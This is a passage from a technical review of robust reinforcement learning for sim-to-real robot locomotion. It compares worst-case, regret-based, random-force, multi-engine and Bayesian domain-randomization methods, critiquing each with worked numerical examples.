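A force represents a heavy torso only indirectly. Tanabe and colleagues instead search the simulator's parameters for the worst domain, using the max-min objective with each parameter limited to an allowed range. Their method, M2TD3, extends TD3, an algorithm that trains a policy together with a network that estimates the policy's future return.

In M2TD3 this value network receives the parameters p as an input, along with the state and the action, but the policy does not receive p. The network can then predict the policy's return in any domain, and its gradient with respect to p shows how to change p so that the return falls. Each update moves the policy's weights towards higher return and the candidate p towards lower return.

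Such a search can get stuck. The policy might do badly both on light robots with slippery feet and on heavy robots with stiff joints, and a single candidate would find only one of these weaknesses. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidates and trains against whichever is worst at the time. It replaces a candidate that comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. On an inverted pendulum with unknown pole mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. The value network also has to be accurate away from the candidates, or the search will miss other bad domains. Training therefore begins with domains from the whole box and gradually concentrates around the candidates.

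Tanabe and colleagues used 19 tasks built from six simulated systems, with one to three uncertain parameters each. They trained ten policies per task and tested them on every combination of ten values per parameter, up to 1,000 in all. M2TD3 had a better average worst-case return than domain randomization on 13 of the 19 tasks. Domain randomization had a better average return over all domains on 13 tasks, though not exactly the same 13.

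The benefit varied by task. On one ant task, M2TD3's worst-case return was 4,130 against 1,640 for domain randomization. On one hopper task it was only 621 against 528, while both methods averaged around 2,600 over all domains, so the hopper presumably still fell in its worst domain. On another hopper task, Small Hopper, domain randomization did better, with 3,420 against 2,880. Its average there was 3,440, so its policies had almost no weak domains for a search to find. Tanabe and colleagues say such losses occur because worst-case returns are generally less stable to optimise than averages.

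They also built a version of RARL in which the adversary chose simulator parameters instead of forces, and compared it with a version of their own method that used the same underlying algorithm. Simultaneous updates gave a higher average worst-case return than alternating ones on all 19 tasks. Another method, which assumes that the parameters can switch to their worst values at every step, did worse than simultaneous updates on 17 tasks. A policy trained for such changes is likely to be overly cautious, since a real hopper's mass does not change in mid-stride.

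Tanabe and colleagues did not test EPOpt, so their results don't show whether a direct search finds better policies than percentile selection does.

### Active domain randomization

Active domain randomization keeps the parameter ranges fixed, like ordinary domain randomization, but learns where in those ranges to sample. (Automatic domain randomization, also abbreviated ADR, widens the ranges.) Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) motivate the method in *Active Domain Randomization* with a lunar lander whose engine strength varies from 8 to 20. Weak engines make landing harder. A policy trained only on strengths between 8 and 11 did better across the whole range than one trained on all strengths equally.

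Usually nobody knows in advance which parameter values are hard, so the method trains a sampler to find them. The sampler consists of 10 or 15 small networks that each move through the parameter space and propose domains, and an extra training term pushes them apart. The policy runs in both a proposed domain and the default simulator, and a classifier learns to distinguish the two kinds of trajectory. The sampler gets a higher reward when the classifier can easily tell a domain's trajectories from the default ones. Once the policy behaves much the same in both, the reward drops and the sampler moves on to other domains.

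This reward measures how different the behaviour is, not how bad the result is. A heavy hopper that moves slowly but safely might be easy to recognise and so attract training it doesn't need. On the lander, the two measures seem to have agreed well enough. The sampler was close to uniform for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines, which the policy had not yet mastered, and finally on weak ones. Unlike CeSoR, the method does not reweight the results to correct for its choice of domains, so the policy optimises neither the average nor the CVaR of the original source distribution.

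On the lander, the learned sampler did nearly as well as the hand-picked range of 8 to 11. Mehta and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to push a puck that usually stopped quickly, then tested it with pucks outside the training range that kept sliding. In all but one region of the test, it came closer to the target than an arm trained with uniform sampling. They then ran policies for two tasks on a real robot arm, with 125 trials for each method and setting. Active sampling did at least as well as uniform sampling, and its results varied less.

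### Domains that no policy can win

Mehta and colleagues initially let the engine strength vary from 6 to 20. Below about 8, the lander almost always hit the ground too fast, whatever the policy did. The sampler concentrated on these domains, and the resulting policies were degenerate. The researchers fixed the problem by raising the lower limit, but only after they had inspected the simulation and realised that the task was nearly impossible at such low engine strengths.

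Percentile selection has the same weakness in a milder form. CVaR provides no training signal when hopeless domains fill the worst fraction. Suppose one domain in ten returns 0 under every policy, all the others return more than 0, and ε is 0.1. In a batch of 240 trajectories, the number of hopeless ones varies around 24. When there are 24 or more, every trajectory EPOpt keeps returns 0. In a little under half of batches there are fewer, so EPOpt also keeps some trajectories from the other domains, but the hopeless ones still make up most of the kept trajectories and add only noise to the update.

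A larger ε would help, but a max-min search has no such setting. RARL's adversary can make even an ordinary domain hopeless if its forces are strong enough.

One reply is to select domains by *regret*, the difference between the best return that any policy could achieve in a domain and the return of the current policy:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\theta,p)=\max_{\theta'}\eta(\theta',p)-\eta(\theta,p).$$

Suppose the best possible returns on three hoppers are 3,400, 2,800 and 0. The third hopper topples at once under any policy. If the current policy earns 3,300, 900 and 0, its regrets are 100, 1,900 and 0. Selecting the lowest return would pick the third hopper, while selecting the highest regret picks the second, where training can help. Tanabe and colleagues describe such methods as an attempt to avoid the excessive caution that worst-case training often produces.

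Nobody knows the best possible return in each domain, and training a specialist for every domain to estimate it would take far too much computation. Ten values for each of the hopper's four parameters would require 10,000 specialists. PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and co-workers proposed in 2020, instead trains one additional policy, the antagonist, alongside the main policy, the protagonist. A third network designs the environments, and its reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. It gets no reward for an impossible environment, because both policies fail there.

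The estimate is too low when the antagonist falls short of the best possible policy. If the antagonist earns 1,200 on the second hopper, the estimated regret is 300 instead of 1,900. If it does no better than the protagonist, the estimate is 0, the same as for a hopper that no policy could control. Luck can also make the estimate too high. Suppose every policy earns 0 or 120 in some domain with equal chance. The true regret is 0, but using the best of several episodes as the best possible return would usually give an estimate of about 60.

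Even exact regret can draw training to domains where no improvement is possible. The best policy for a heavy hopper may differ from the best one for a light hopper, and a policy that can't tell them apart has to compromise. In the earlier example of going left or right in two domains that look the same, the best policy tosses a coin, which leaves a regret of 50 in both. An adversary that picks the highest regret would keep choosing these two domains, even if training could reduce a regret of 40 to zero in a third.

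### Which real errors each method can represent

A perturbation prepares a policy for a real error most directly if it can reproduce the error's effect on the robot. If a hopper's torso is 1 kg heavier than expected, the extra mass is equivalent to a downward force of about 10 newtons on the torso, plus a force that resists the torso's acceleration. RARL's hopper adversary pushes only the foot, so it can't reproduce this effect exactly.

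An adversary that alters motor commands can imitate a short delay. A robot that responds one step late carries out the previous command instead of the current one. If successive commands never differ by more than 0.25, the adversary from the population experiments could in principle make the same change. It can't add weight to the torso because it acts only through the motors. The researchers think their tests with altered mass and friction were probably outside what their adversaries could represent.

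| Method | What it perturbs | What limits it | Real errors it can stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile selection (EPOpt) | Simulator parameters, fixed within an episode | The source distribution and ε | Wrong values of the parameters that vary |
| RARL | Forces on chosen body parts, at every step | A maximum force | Pushes, wind and drag; friction or load errors that act on those parts |
| Adversary populations | Motor commands, at every step | A maximum change per command | Weak or biased motors, short delays |
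| CoDRA | A force on one body part, at every step | A maximum force, and a reward that counts the force used | Pushes and wind; some errors in mass |
| Nie and colleagues | Motor commands, at every step | A maximum change per command | Weak or biased motors, short delays |
| Herremans and colleagues | The predicted next state, during planning | A radius around the prediction | Any error with a small effect per step, including a missing mechanism |
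| M2TD3 | Simulator parameters, fixed within an episode | A box of allowed values | Wrong values of those parameters, however unlikely |
| Active domain randomization | Simulator parameters, fixed within an episode | Fixed ranges, and a term that keeps samples diverse | Wrong values of the parameters that vary |
| Regret selection (PAIRED) | The design of the environment | The set of possible designs, and no reward where the antagonist does no better | Wrong values of the design's parameters, where the antagonist can do better |

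## Robustness to effects the simulators leave out

Percentile selection prepares a policy for errors in the parameters that vary during training. Rajeswaran and colleagues claimed that EPOpt also makes policies robust to effects outside the ensemble, and they tested this with the hopper's torso mass. They trained a policy at ε = 0.1 on an ensemble in which friction, joint damping and joint inertia varied as before, but torso mass was fixed at 6. They then ran the policy on hoppers with other torso masses, without further training.

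The policy worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had also varied in training. The comparison policy was trained on a single hopper of mass 6, and policies trained this way had fallen over at masses only slightly different from the one they were trained on. The paper gives the result only as a plot, so it is hard to say how much narrower the range was.

Mass is one of the two parameters that affect the hopper most, so not varying it in training made the test demanding. But MuJoCo represents mass correctly, and both training and testing took place in MuJoCo. The experiment therefore tests robustness to a parameter that was not varied, and provides no evidence about a missing mechanism, such as play in a gearbox, or about real hardware. Rajeswaran and colleagues define unmodeled effects as differences in physical parameters that do not vary across the ensemble,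 so their claim is narrower than the term suggests.

The test did not include a policy trained on the same ensemble at ε = 1, so it also does not show what selecting hard domains contributed. Varying friction, damping and inertia alone might have been enough, although the earlier comparison with optimal transport perturbations suggests this would not work on every task.

### Why varied friction might prepare a policy for a heavy torso

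Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, show that any change in a simulator's parameters is equivalent to an extra force or torque on the unchanged robot. Leaving motor errors aside, the robot's equation of motion is

$$M(q)\,\ddot q+C(q,\dot q)+G(q)+\tau_{\text{contact}}=\tau_{\text{input}} .$$

Here q lists the positions of the joints and the torso, M describes how mass resists acceleration, C collects the terms that depend on velocity, G is gravity, and τ_input is what the motors apply. Now write each term as its nominal value (with a bar) plus the deviation that new parameters cause (with a tilde), and move the deviations to the right:

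$$\bar M\ddot q+\bar C+\bar G+\bar\tau_{\text{contact}}=\tau_{\text{input}}+\tau_p,\qquad \tau_p=-\big(\tilde M\ddot q+\tilde C+\tilde G+\tilde\tau_{\text{contact}}\big).$$

A hopper with the wrong parameters thus moves exactly like the nominal hopper with an additional τ_p, which depends on the hopper's state. A heavier torso changes M, C and G. Higher joint inertia also changes M, and higher damping resists joint motion. An ensemble that varies joint inertia and damping therefore trains the policy on legs that respond sluggishly, which is part of the effect of a heavy torso. But none of the three varied parameters changes G, so no source hopper has to hold up extra weight.

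In the omitted-mass test, the policy worked on heavier hoppers even though no source hopper produced the τ_p of a heavier torso. Cha and colleagues write that transfer by domain randomization requires that the simulator can produce the real robot's τ_p with some setting of its parameters. Given the test result, this cannot be strictly true if only the settings used in training count.

One possible explanation is that different errors lead to the same states. A slippery floor and a heavy torso may both leave the hopper pitched forward at take-off. A policy that has learned to recover from that pitch can do so whatever the cause, while a policy trained on a single hopper may never have encountered it. This is conjecture, since the test measured returns, not the states the hoppers visited.

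Another possible explanation is that training on an ensemble favours policies that respond to feedback over policies that follow a fixed torque schedule. Suppose a knee has to carry an unexpected load of 1.5 N·m. If its motor pulls towards a target angle with 15 N·m per radian of error, the knee settles 0.1 radians from the target. If the motor follows a torque schedule suited to the expected load, nothing opposes the extra 1.5 N·m, and the error grows roughly with the square of time. A schedule also produces a different motion in every source domain, so training on an ensemble should discourage it. The hopper policy outputs torques directly, so it has to learn any such feedback. Selecting hard domains might strengthen the effect, because a schedule fails worst in the domains furthest from the one it suits. Nobody has tested either step on the omitted-mass policies.

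The review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) describes a similar assumption as fundamental to domain randomization, namely that a policy able to handle sufficiently diverse training environments is more likely to work in the real world.

Policies can also be robust without being trained on an ensemble. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) reports that policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot, transferred from simulation to hardware even though the dynamics were not randomized in training. The policies worked across several gaits and speeds and withstood common disturbances. The paper recommends randomizing only the parameters that matter, and only when tests in simulation show a need. When a policy trained on an ensemble succeeds on an unfamiliar robot, this is therefore weak evidence that the ensemble helped, unless a policy trained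 on a single model fails on the same robot.

### A bound on what the policy can lose

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, limit how far a policy's return can differ between a simulator and reality. Applied to a source domain p and the target 𝒲, their result gives

$$\eta_{\mathcal W}(\theta)\;\ge\;\eta(\theta,p)-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L\,\Delta(p).$$

The return in the target is at least the return in the source domain minus a constant times Δ(p), the distance between their dynamics. Δ(p) is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between where the robot ends up one step later in the two domains. If the physics is deterministic, this difference is the distance between the two next states. If it is random, the difference is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of next states, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one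 distribution into the other. The constant L limits how sharply future return in the target depends on the state, so two states a distance d apart differ in future return by at most Ld. Both domains must have the same rewards and starting states.

The proof is short. Let D be the largest difference, over all states, between the policy's future return in the two domains. After one step, the two robots are at most Δ apart, which accounts for a difference of at most LΔ. From there on, the difference between the domains is again at most D. Both amounts lie one step in the future, so

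$$D\le\gamma\,(L\Delta+D)\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad D\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L\Delta .$$

The bound holds for every source domain, and one near the target generally gives the most useful guarantee. But the designer doesn't know which source domain is nearest, and if the policy fails there, the guarantee is weak even when the policy's average return is high. Selecting hard domains for training can raise the bound's first term, η(θ, p), where it would otherwise be low.

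However, selection does not change Δ. If every source torso has a mass of 6 and the target's is 8, the distance is the same at ε = 0.1 as at ε = 1. Varying the mass or adding a missing mechanism to the simulator would reduce it. Training might also lower L, which Lei and colleagues treat as the same constant for all policies. If a policy recovers from small disturbances, a small change of state reduces its return only slightly. So if policies do learn to use feedback from training on an ensemble, the benefit would appear in the bound as a lower L.

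The bound is numerically very loose. The factor γ/(1−γ) is 9 at γ = 0.9, 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999. If rewards lie between 0 and 4 per step and γ is 0.99, the discounted return cannot exceed 400. If the modelling error in a single step can change future return by 4, or 1% of that maximum, the bound allows a loss of 396, which is nearly the entire maximum return.

The factor is so large because the bound assumes that the error is as harmful as possible at every step and that the damage adds up. In practice, some errors cancel and feedback corrects others. Δ also includes states that the policy never reaches, such as a hopper lying upside down. L may not be finite for the hopper, because an episode ends when the torso drops below a height of 0.7. A hopper just above that height may recover and earn a large return, while one just below it earns nothing more. The bound is useful for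 seeing which quantities matter, but it cannot certify a hopper's performance.

### Random forces in place of random parameters

If every parameter error is equivalent to some extra force or torque, a designer could apply random forces and keep the parameters fixed. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, tested this on a real robot arm with seven joints. Their method, random force injection, adds a new random force to each moving part of the simulation at every step. The forces average to zero, and the designer sets only their maximum sizes. Unlike the forces applied by the learned adversaries described earlier, these are not chosen to exploit the policy's weaknesses.

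The arm had to reach a point above a table, push a puck to a goal, or tilt a plate so that the puck slid to a goal. Each method trained in simulation and then had seven attempts per goal on the real arm, with three goals for reaching, three for pushing and one for sliding. These are the success rates of policies without memory:

| Training | Reaching: simulated / real | Pushing: simulated / real | Sliding: simulated / real |
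|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 100% / 19% | 100% / 19% | 100% / 0% |
| Random parameters | 99% / 62% | 55% / 33% | 40% / 0% |
| Random forces | 100% / 86% | 100% / 81% | 78% / 14% |
| Random forces, observation noise and delay | 99% / 71% | 64% / 38% | 56% / 0% |

Without randomization, policies that were perfect in simulation mostly failed on the real arm. Policies trained with random forces did better than those trained with random parameters on all three tasks, but the samples are small. On sliding, the policy trained with random forces succeeded in one of seven runs (14%) and dropped the puck in four, while the policy trained with random parameters never dropped it.

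The policy trained on random parameters succeeded in only 55% of simulated pushing episodes drawn from its own training distribution, so its much worse result on the real arm must be partly a failure to learn the task, not only a failure to transfer. Parameter randomization varied 31 to 67 parameters, depending on the task, and some combinations made the simulator behave so badly that learning suffered. Valassakis and colleagues compared returns as well as success rates and saw no clear overall winner. They concluded that random forces did no worse and were much easier to use, with 7 to 13 ranges to set. Setting these took them a few hours, compared with several days for the parameters.

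Their intuition is that the forces make the states seen in simulation varied enough to include those that occur in reality. This is the same conjecture as the one about the pitched hopper, and the experiment doesn't test it directly either.

Forces that change at every step are a poor imitation of a heavy torso, though, because they mostly cancel out over an episode, while extra weight always pulls in the same direction. If each force is drawn independently and uniformly between −F and F, its standard deviation is 0.58F, but that of the average over 100 steps is only 0.058F.

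In *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization* (2024), Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues therefore added torque offsets that stay constant for a whole episode. Their controllers pulled each joint towards a target angle, as in the knee example. With stiffness K, an offset τ moves the joint's resting position by τ/K, as does a payload that exerts the same torque. In their preferred version, ERFI-50, half of the simulated robots receive new random torques at every step and the other half receive constant offsets.

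They applied these torques only at the joints. When they also perturbed the body of the ANYmal C, a four-legged robot, with forces above about 5 N, it learned to bounce on all four legs at once. This gait was robust but wasted energy, and they considered it unsuitable for the real robot.

To test the method, they trained in one physics engine, Isaac Gym, and had the robot climb 50 random staircases in another, RaiSim. The test simulation also included a learned model of the robot's springy motors, and all the policies trained with random torques had been trained without it. This goes further than EPOpt's experiment because the target contained a mechanism missing from training. The tests also changed one quantity at a time, such as the mass of the robot's base, which was always 27 kg in training and ranged from 22 to 65 kg in the test.

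Plain random force injection was the least robust method. ERFI-50 and the constant offsets alone averaged 53% higher success rates than it did across the range of masses. They often came close to a policy trained with extensive parameter randomization and the learned motor model, and sometimes beat it. With an unmodeled arm mounted on the robot, their advantage over plain random forces grew to roughly 62%. Since the offsets alone did about as well as ERFI-50, most of the robustness to mass seems to have come from them, as expected from the cancelling argument. ERFI-50 also worked on two real four-legged robots, the ANYmal C and the smaller Unitree A1.

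Campanaro and colleagues argue that random torques also imitate delay, because they make a joint reach its target early or late. *HiLo* (2025), which applies the method to a humanoid, reports that the torques fail to account for response delay and adds a random delay separately. Adding it separately seems safer, because a delayed motor executes an old command. Its error therefore depends on how quickly the commands are changing, which has no effect on a random torque.

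A constant offset is similarly limited as a model of weight, because it acts all the time, whereas a payload loads a leg mainly while its foot is on the ground. Cha and colleagues address this with perturbations that depend on the robot's state. At the start of each episode, they draw random weights for a small neural network that takes the robot's state as input and outputs extra torques for the joints and a force on the body. They do not train the network. Its random weights give each episode a different, consistent relationship between state and disturbance, including relationships that no simulator parameter could produce. They limit the joint torques to 50 N·m and the force on the body to 80 N, and apply them to only half of the simulated robots.

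Cha and colleagues compared this method with parameter randomization and with an ERFI baseline on TOCABI, a humanoid 180 cm tall that weighs about 100 kg. All three methods included random delays of up to 10 ms. After training in Isaac Gym, the robots had to walk at 0.8 m/s in MuJoCo. In one test, each joint had an added spring that pulled it back to its starting position, a mechanism absent from all training. The average speeds were:

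| Test | Random parameters | ERFI | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal robot | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Maximum joint damping and friction | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Springs in the joints | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

With the springs, the policy trained with random networks kept 43% of its nominal speed, and the ERFI policy kept 8%. In another test, which lasted 60 seconds, the robots walked with altered feet on soft, uneven ground. Each method had three separately trained policies. The robots fell within 6 seconds with all three policies trained on random parameters, and later with two of the three ERFI policies. They stayed up with all three policies trained with random networks.

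These results are good evidence that disturbances during training can prepare a policy for some mechanisms missing from the simulators. They are weaker evidence against parameter randomization, because that baseline already walked at only about half the commanded speed on the nominal robot, an average shortfall of 0.38 m/s. In a separate test on the nominal robot at the same commanded speed, its root-mean-square error was only 0.20 m/s. This error should be at least as large as the average shortfall, so the two tests probably differed, perhaps in which training runs they included.

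The policy trained with random networks also outperformed the baseline in Isaac Gym, under the parameter ranges the baseline had trained on. It succeeded in 99.7% of episodes without having trained on changes in mass or friction, compared with 94.1% for the baseline and 82.3% for ERFI. When Cha and colleagues widened most of the ranges by 10%, its success rate fell to 98.4% and the baseline's fell to 89.5%. Some of its advantage may therefore come from better training in general rather than from better coverage of mechanisms missing from the simulator.

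On the real TOCABI robot, policies from all three methods walked about equally well across a laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, every policy trained on random parameters fell, some of the ERFI policies fell or veered off course, and every policy trained with random networks crossed the mat.

### Training across several physics engines

Random forces add disturbances without modeling the mechanism behind them, such as how a foot grips the floor. Lei and colleagues instead vary the equations by training one policy in several physics engines at once, each with its own contact model and method of advancing time. Their platform, PolySim, matches friction, masses, motor settings and time steps across the engines as closely as possible, so that most of the remaining variation comes from the engines themselves.

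The task was to make a simulated humanoid imitate 14 recorded human motions. An attempt failed if the average error in the position of its body parts ever exceeded 0.5 m. Lei and colleagues trained in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis, and kept MuJoCo for testing. Asterisks in this table of success rates mark engines that were part of the training:

| Training engines | Tested in Isaac Gym | Tested in Isaac Sim | Tested in MuJoCo |
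|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| Isaac Gym | 100%* | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | 95.7%* | 3.6% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40.0% | 100%* | 10.0% |
| All three | 92.9%* | 100%* | 56.4% |

The single-engine rows show how much a policy can depend on its engine. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim come from the same company, yet a policy that was perfect in Isaac Gym failed two-thirds of the time in Isaac Sim.

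In MuJoCo, the three-engine policy beat the policies trained only in Genesis, Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim by 44.3, 6.4 and 52.8 percentage points, respectively. The paper's abstract gives the 52.8-point gain, which is over the weakest of the three. A designer who could test the single-engine policies in another engine would choose the Isaac Gym policy, which trails by 6.4 points. The published rates are consistent with 140 test runs, ten for each motion, in which case 6.4 points is nine runs. The three-engine policy also took 5.0 seconds per training iteration, compared with 2.1 for Isaac Gym alone, so the Isaac Gym policy could have trained for more than twice as many iterations in the same time.

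Adding an engine to the training mixture does not always help. In MuJoCo, the mixture of Isaac Sim and Genesis did slightly worse than Genesis alone, 10.0% against 12.1%. In Isaac Gym, the same mixture reached 40.0%, far above either engine alone. The mixture of Isaac Gym and Genesis reached 82.9% in Isaac Sim, also better than either alone. Training in the engines one after another worked poorly because the policy tended to forget the earlier ones.

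Lei and colleagues also compared PolySim with ordinary parameter randomization, but report results for only one motion. On that motion, the three-engine policy always succeeded in MuJoCo, while policies trained with random parameters in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded 10% of the time. PolySim policies also ran successfully on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. However, those policies had also trained with random parameters, and no single-engine policy ran on the robot for comparison.

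To explain why mixing engines should help, Lei and colleagues prove a theorem about an imaginary simulator Q. At every step, Q picks engine i with probability wᵢ and lets it determine the next state:

$$T_Q(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,T_i(\cdot\mid s,a).$$

A simulator's gap is the largest difference between its predicted return and the real return for any policy in a given class. According to the theorem, Q's gap is no larger than that of the best single engine for any class of policies. The proof assumes that reality is strictly closer to the best possible mixture than to any single engine.

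They picture the engines as points with reality somewhere between them, so that a mixture can land nearer to it. But mixing probabilities is different from averaging outcomes. Suppose a real foot slides 2 cm, while one engine predicts 1 cm and another predicts 3 cm. An equal mixture predicts 1 cm half of the time and 3 cm the other half. It never predicts 2 cm, and its average error is still 1 cm, the same as for either engine. If the real next state is deterministic, which is roughly true of a robot whose full state is known, the mixture's distance from reality in any state is

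$$\Delta_Q(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i(s,a).$$

This is a weighted average, so the mixture is never closer to reality in a given state than the best engine for that state. The assumption can still hold because the proof uses each engine's largest error over all states. If one engine is wrong by 2 cm on hard floors and exact on soft ones, and the other is the reverse, an equal mixture is wrong by 1 cm on both. But no mixture satisfies the assumption if all the engines make their largest errors in the same state, such as when a foot is starting to slip.

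The weights matter too. If one engine is wrong by 1 cm everywhere and another by 3 cm everywhere, an equal mixture is wrong by 2 cm, so it is best to drop the worse engine. Finding good weights requires knowledge of the real dynamics, which the designer lacks.

Even with the right weights, the proof establishes only that the upper limit on the gap is lower for the mixture than for a single engine. If the limit is 50 for an engine and 40 for the mixture, the actual gaps could still be 5 and 20. Lei and colleagues try to fix this by asserting that some policy comes arbitrarily close to the engine's limit. The theorem requires this to be true of every class of policies, but it cannot be. If a class contains a single policy and one engine predicts its return exactly, that engine has a gap of zero and the mixture may well do worse.

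The larger problem is that PolySim doesn't train in Q. Each simulated robot stays in one engine, so the policy maximises the average of its returns in the separate engines. Applying the earlier bound to each engine gives

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\,\eta_i(\theta)-\eta_{\mathcal W}(\theta)\Big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L\sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i ,$$

where ηᵢ is the return in engine i and Δᵢ is that engine's largest error. The right side is an average of the limits for the single engines, so it can't be lower than the limit for the best one. For the training that Lei and colleagues actually carried out, this argument gives no advantage over the best single engine.

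Keeping one engine per robot may still be the better design. Suppose that at every step one engine pushes the robot 1 cm too far forward and another pushes it 1 cm too far back. In Q most of these errors cancel, and after 100 steps the robot is typically about 10 cm off. In PolySim it is 100 cm off unless the policy corrects for the drift. Similarly, fresh random torques mostly cancel while constant offsets add up, and in tests by Campanaro and colleagues the constant offsets produced more robust policies.

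A simpler explanation for PolySim's gains in unseen engines is that the choice of engine acts as one more parameter of the source distribution. A policy that exploits a quirk of one contact model loses return in the other engines, so training discourages such exploits. This is plausible but remains a conjecture. It also concerns only the use of an ensemble, because PolySim trains on episodes from all its engines and does not concentrate on the one where the policy does worst.

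## Reweighting the simulated domains with real data

Training with random forces and extra physics engines prepares a policy for the target domain without using any data from it. The second phase of EPOpt's loop uses target data to revise the source distribution after each episode in the target domain.

### From one trajectory to a new distribution

By Bayes' rule, the probability of parameters p after a trajectory τ is

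$$\mathbb{P}(p\mid\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{P}(\tau\mid p)\,\mathcal{P}(p),$$

where 𝒫 is the current source distribution, here called the prior, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the simulator's transition probabilities. The policy doesn't receive p, so its factors are the same for every candidate and cancel. If the starting state doesn't depend on p either, only the likelihood of the observed transitions remains:

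$$\mathcal{L}(\tau\mid p)=\prod_t \mathcal{T}_p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

To compute one factor, the program puts simulator p into the observed state, applies the recorded action and finds the probability of the observed next state. A deterministic simulator would assign zero probability to every next state but one, so Rajeswaran and colleagues treat transitions as random, which also accounts for sensor error.

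Z has no convenient formula for a hopper, so they approximate the posterior with samples:

1. Draw candidate settings p₁, …, p_M from a sampling density g.
2. Compute the likelihood of the observed transitions under each candidate.
3. Give candidate i the weight wᵢ ∝ 𝓛(τ | pᵢ) · 𝒫(pᵢ)/g(pᵢ), and scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Fit the new source distribution to the weighted candidates. For a Gaussian, its mean is Σ wᵢpᵢ, and its covariance is the weighted covariance of the candidates.

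The ratio in the third step corrects for drawing candidates from the sampling density g instead of the prior. If heavy torsos are twice as likely under g as under the prior, each heavy candidate counts half as much. g can therefore cover regions where the prior probability is low.

Suppose the target is a cart with a mass of 3, 6 or 9 kg, each equally likely and sampled equally often. A force of 18 newtons should accelerate it at 6, 3 or 2 m/s², respectively. The measured acceleration is 2.4 m/s², with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5 m/s², so the likelihood of each mass is proportional to exp(−2 × error²), where the error is the difference between the predicted and measured accelerations.

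| Mass | Predicted acceleration | Error | Relative likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3.6 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.00 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.487 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.726 | 0.60 |

A Gaussian fitted to these weights has a mean of 7.8 and a standard deviation of about 1.5. Before the measurement the mean was 6 and the standard deviation 2.4.

If the prior had given the masses probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, with the candidates still sampled evenly, the ratios 𝒫/g would be 0.75, 1.5 and 0.75. The posterior would then favour mass 6, by 0.57 to 0.43.

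The assumed noise matters as much as the prior. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the same measurement would give mass 9 a probability of 0.83, and with a standard deviation of 1 it would give the two heavier masses almost equal probabilities. A designer who underestimates the noise therefore gets a distribution that narrows too fast.

### When every candidate is wrong

Now suppose the cart's true mass is 6 and it is subject to a constant drag of 3.6 newtons, which the simulator doesn't model. The acceleration is then (18 − 3.6)/6 = 2.4, which matches the measurement, but the update has put most of its weight on the wrong mass.

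More data of the same kind make this worse. Each measurement of 2.4 multiplies the odds of mass 9 against mass 6 by e^0.4, or about 1.5. After ten measurements that average 2.4, the posterior probability of mass 9 is 0.98, and after twenty it is 0.9997. A hopper episode contains up to 1,000 transitions, so if each were this misleading, a single episode could put almost all the posterior probability on mass 9.

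The error appears when the cart has to move differently. At a force of 36, mass 9 predicts an acceleration of 4.0, but the true value is (36 − 3.6)/6 = 5.4. Mass 6 without drag predicts 6.0, which is much closer. The data have moved the distribution away from a domain that would have been fairly accurate at both forces and toward one that is accurate only near the force already tried.

Allowing masses between the three candidates doesn't solve the problem. A mass of 7.5 reproduces the acceleration at 18 newtons exactly, but it predicts an acceleration of 4.8 at 36 newtons.

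Bayes' rule can't reveal this kind of error because it only compares the candidates with one another, but a separate check of the best candidate's prediction against the data could. The average of 25 measurements has a standard error of 0.1, so an average of 2.4 would be four standard errors from the 2.0 that mass 9 predicts. That is good evidence against mass 9, even though mass 9 is still the best of the three candidates. The perfect fit at mass 7.5 would pass this check, and only a measurement at another force would show the error.

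### EPOpt's adaptation test

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the update on a hopper whose torso mass and ground friction both varied. They placed the target far from the likely region of the initial source distribution. Samples from the prior would seldom have been near the target, so they drew candidates uniformly. They added one episode from the target in each round.

After five episodes, the policy's return in the target domain exceeded 2,500, roughly the return for a full episode of hopping. After 11 episodes, EPOpt had found a good policy. According to the paper, TRPO would need more than 20,000 episodes in the target domain to do as well from random initial weights. The source distribution moved gradually and matched the target accurately after ten rounds.

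The comparison counts only episodes in the target domain. That is the right count if every real episode risks breaking a robot, but it leaves out the simulated episodes. The paper doesn't state how many of those the test used. If each round had trained a policy on 36,000 episodes, as in the smallest main hopper experiment, 11 rounds would have taken almost 400,000. Starting each round from the previous policy would reduce this number considerably.

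The target was also a simulated hopper, defined by the same two parameters as the candidates, mass and friction. One candidate setting therefore matched it exactly, so the test could not fail in the way the cart example does. The test shows that the update can find a distant setting with little data when the family of models includes the target.

The experiment also omits an obvious comparison with a policy trained across the whole plane without target data. EPOpt policies had already handled masses from 3 to 9 in direct transfer. The researchers also did not compare the posterior with a single best estimate updated from the same episodes. In their conclusion, they claim that Bayesian adaptation has an advantage over maximum-likelihood estimation, especially with unmodeled effects, but the adaptation test includes neither that comparison nor an unmodeled effect.

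### More parameters, fewer useful samples

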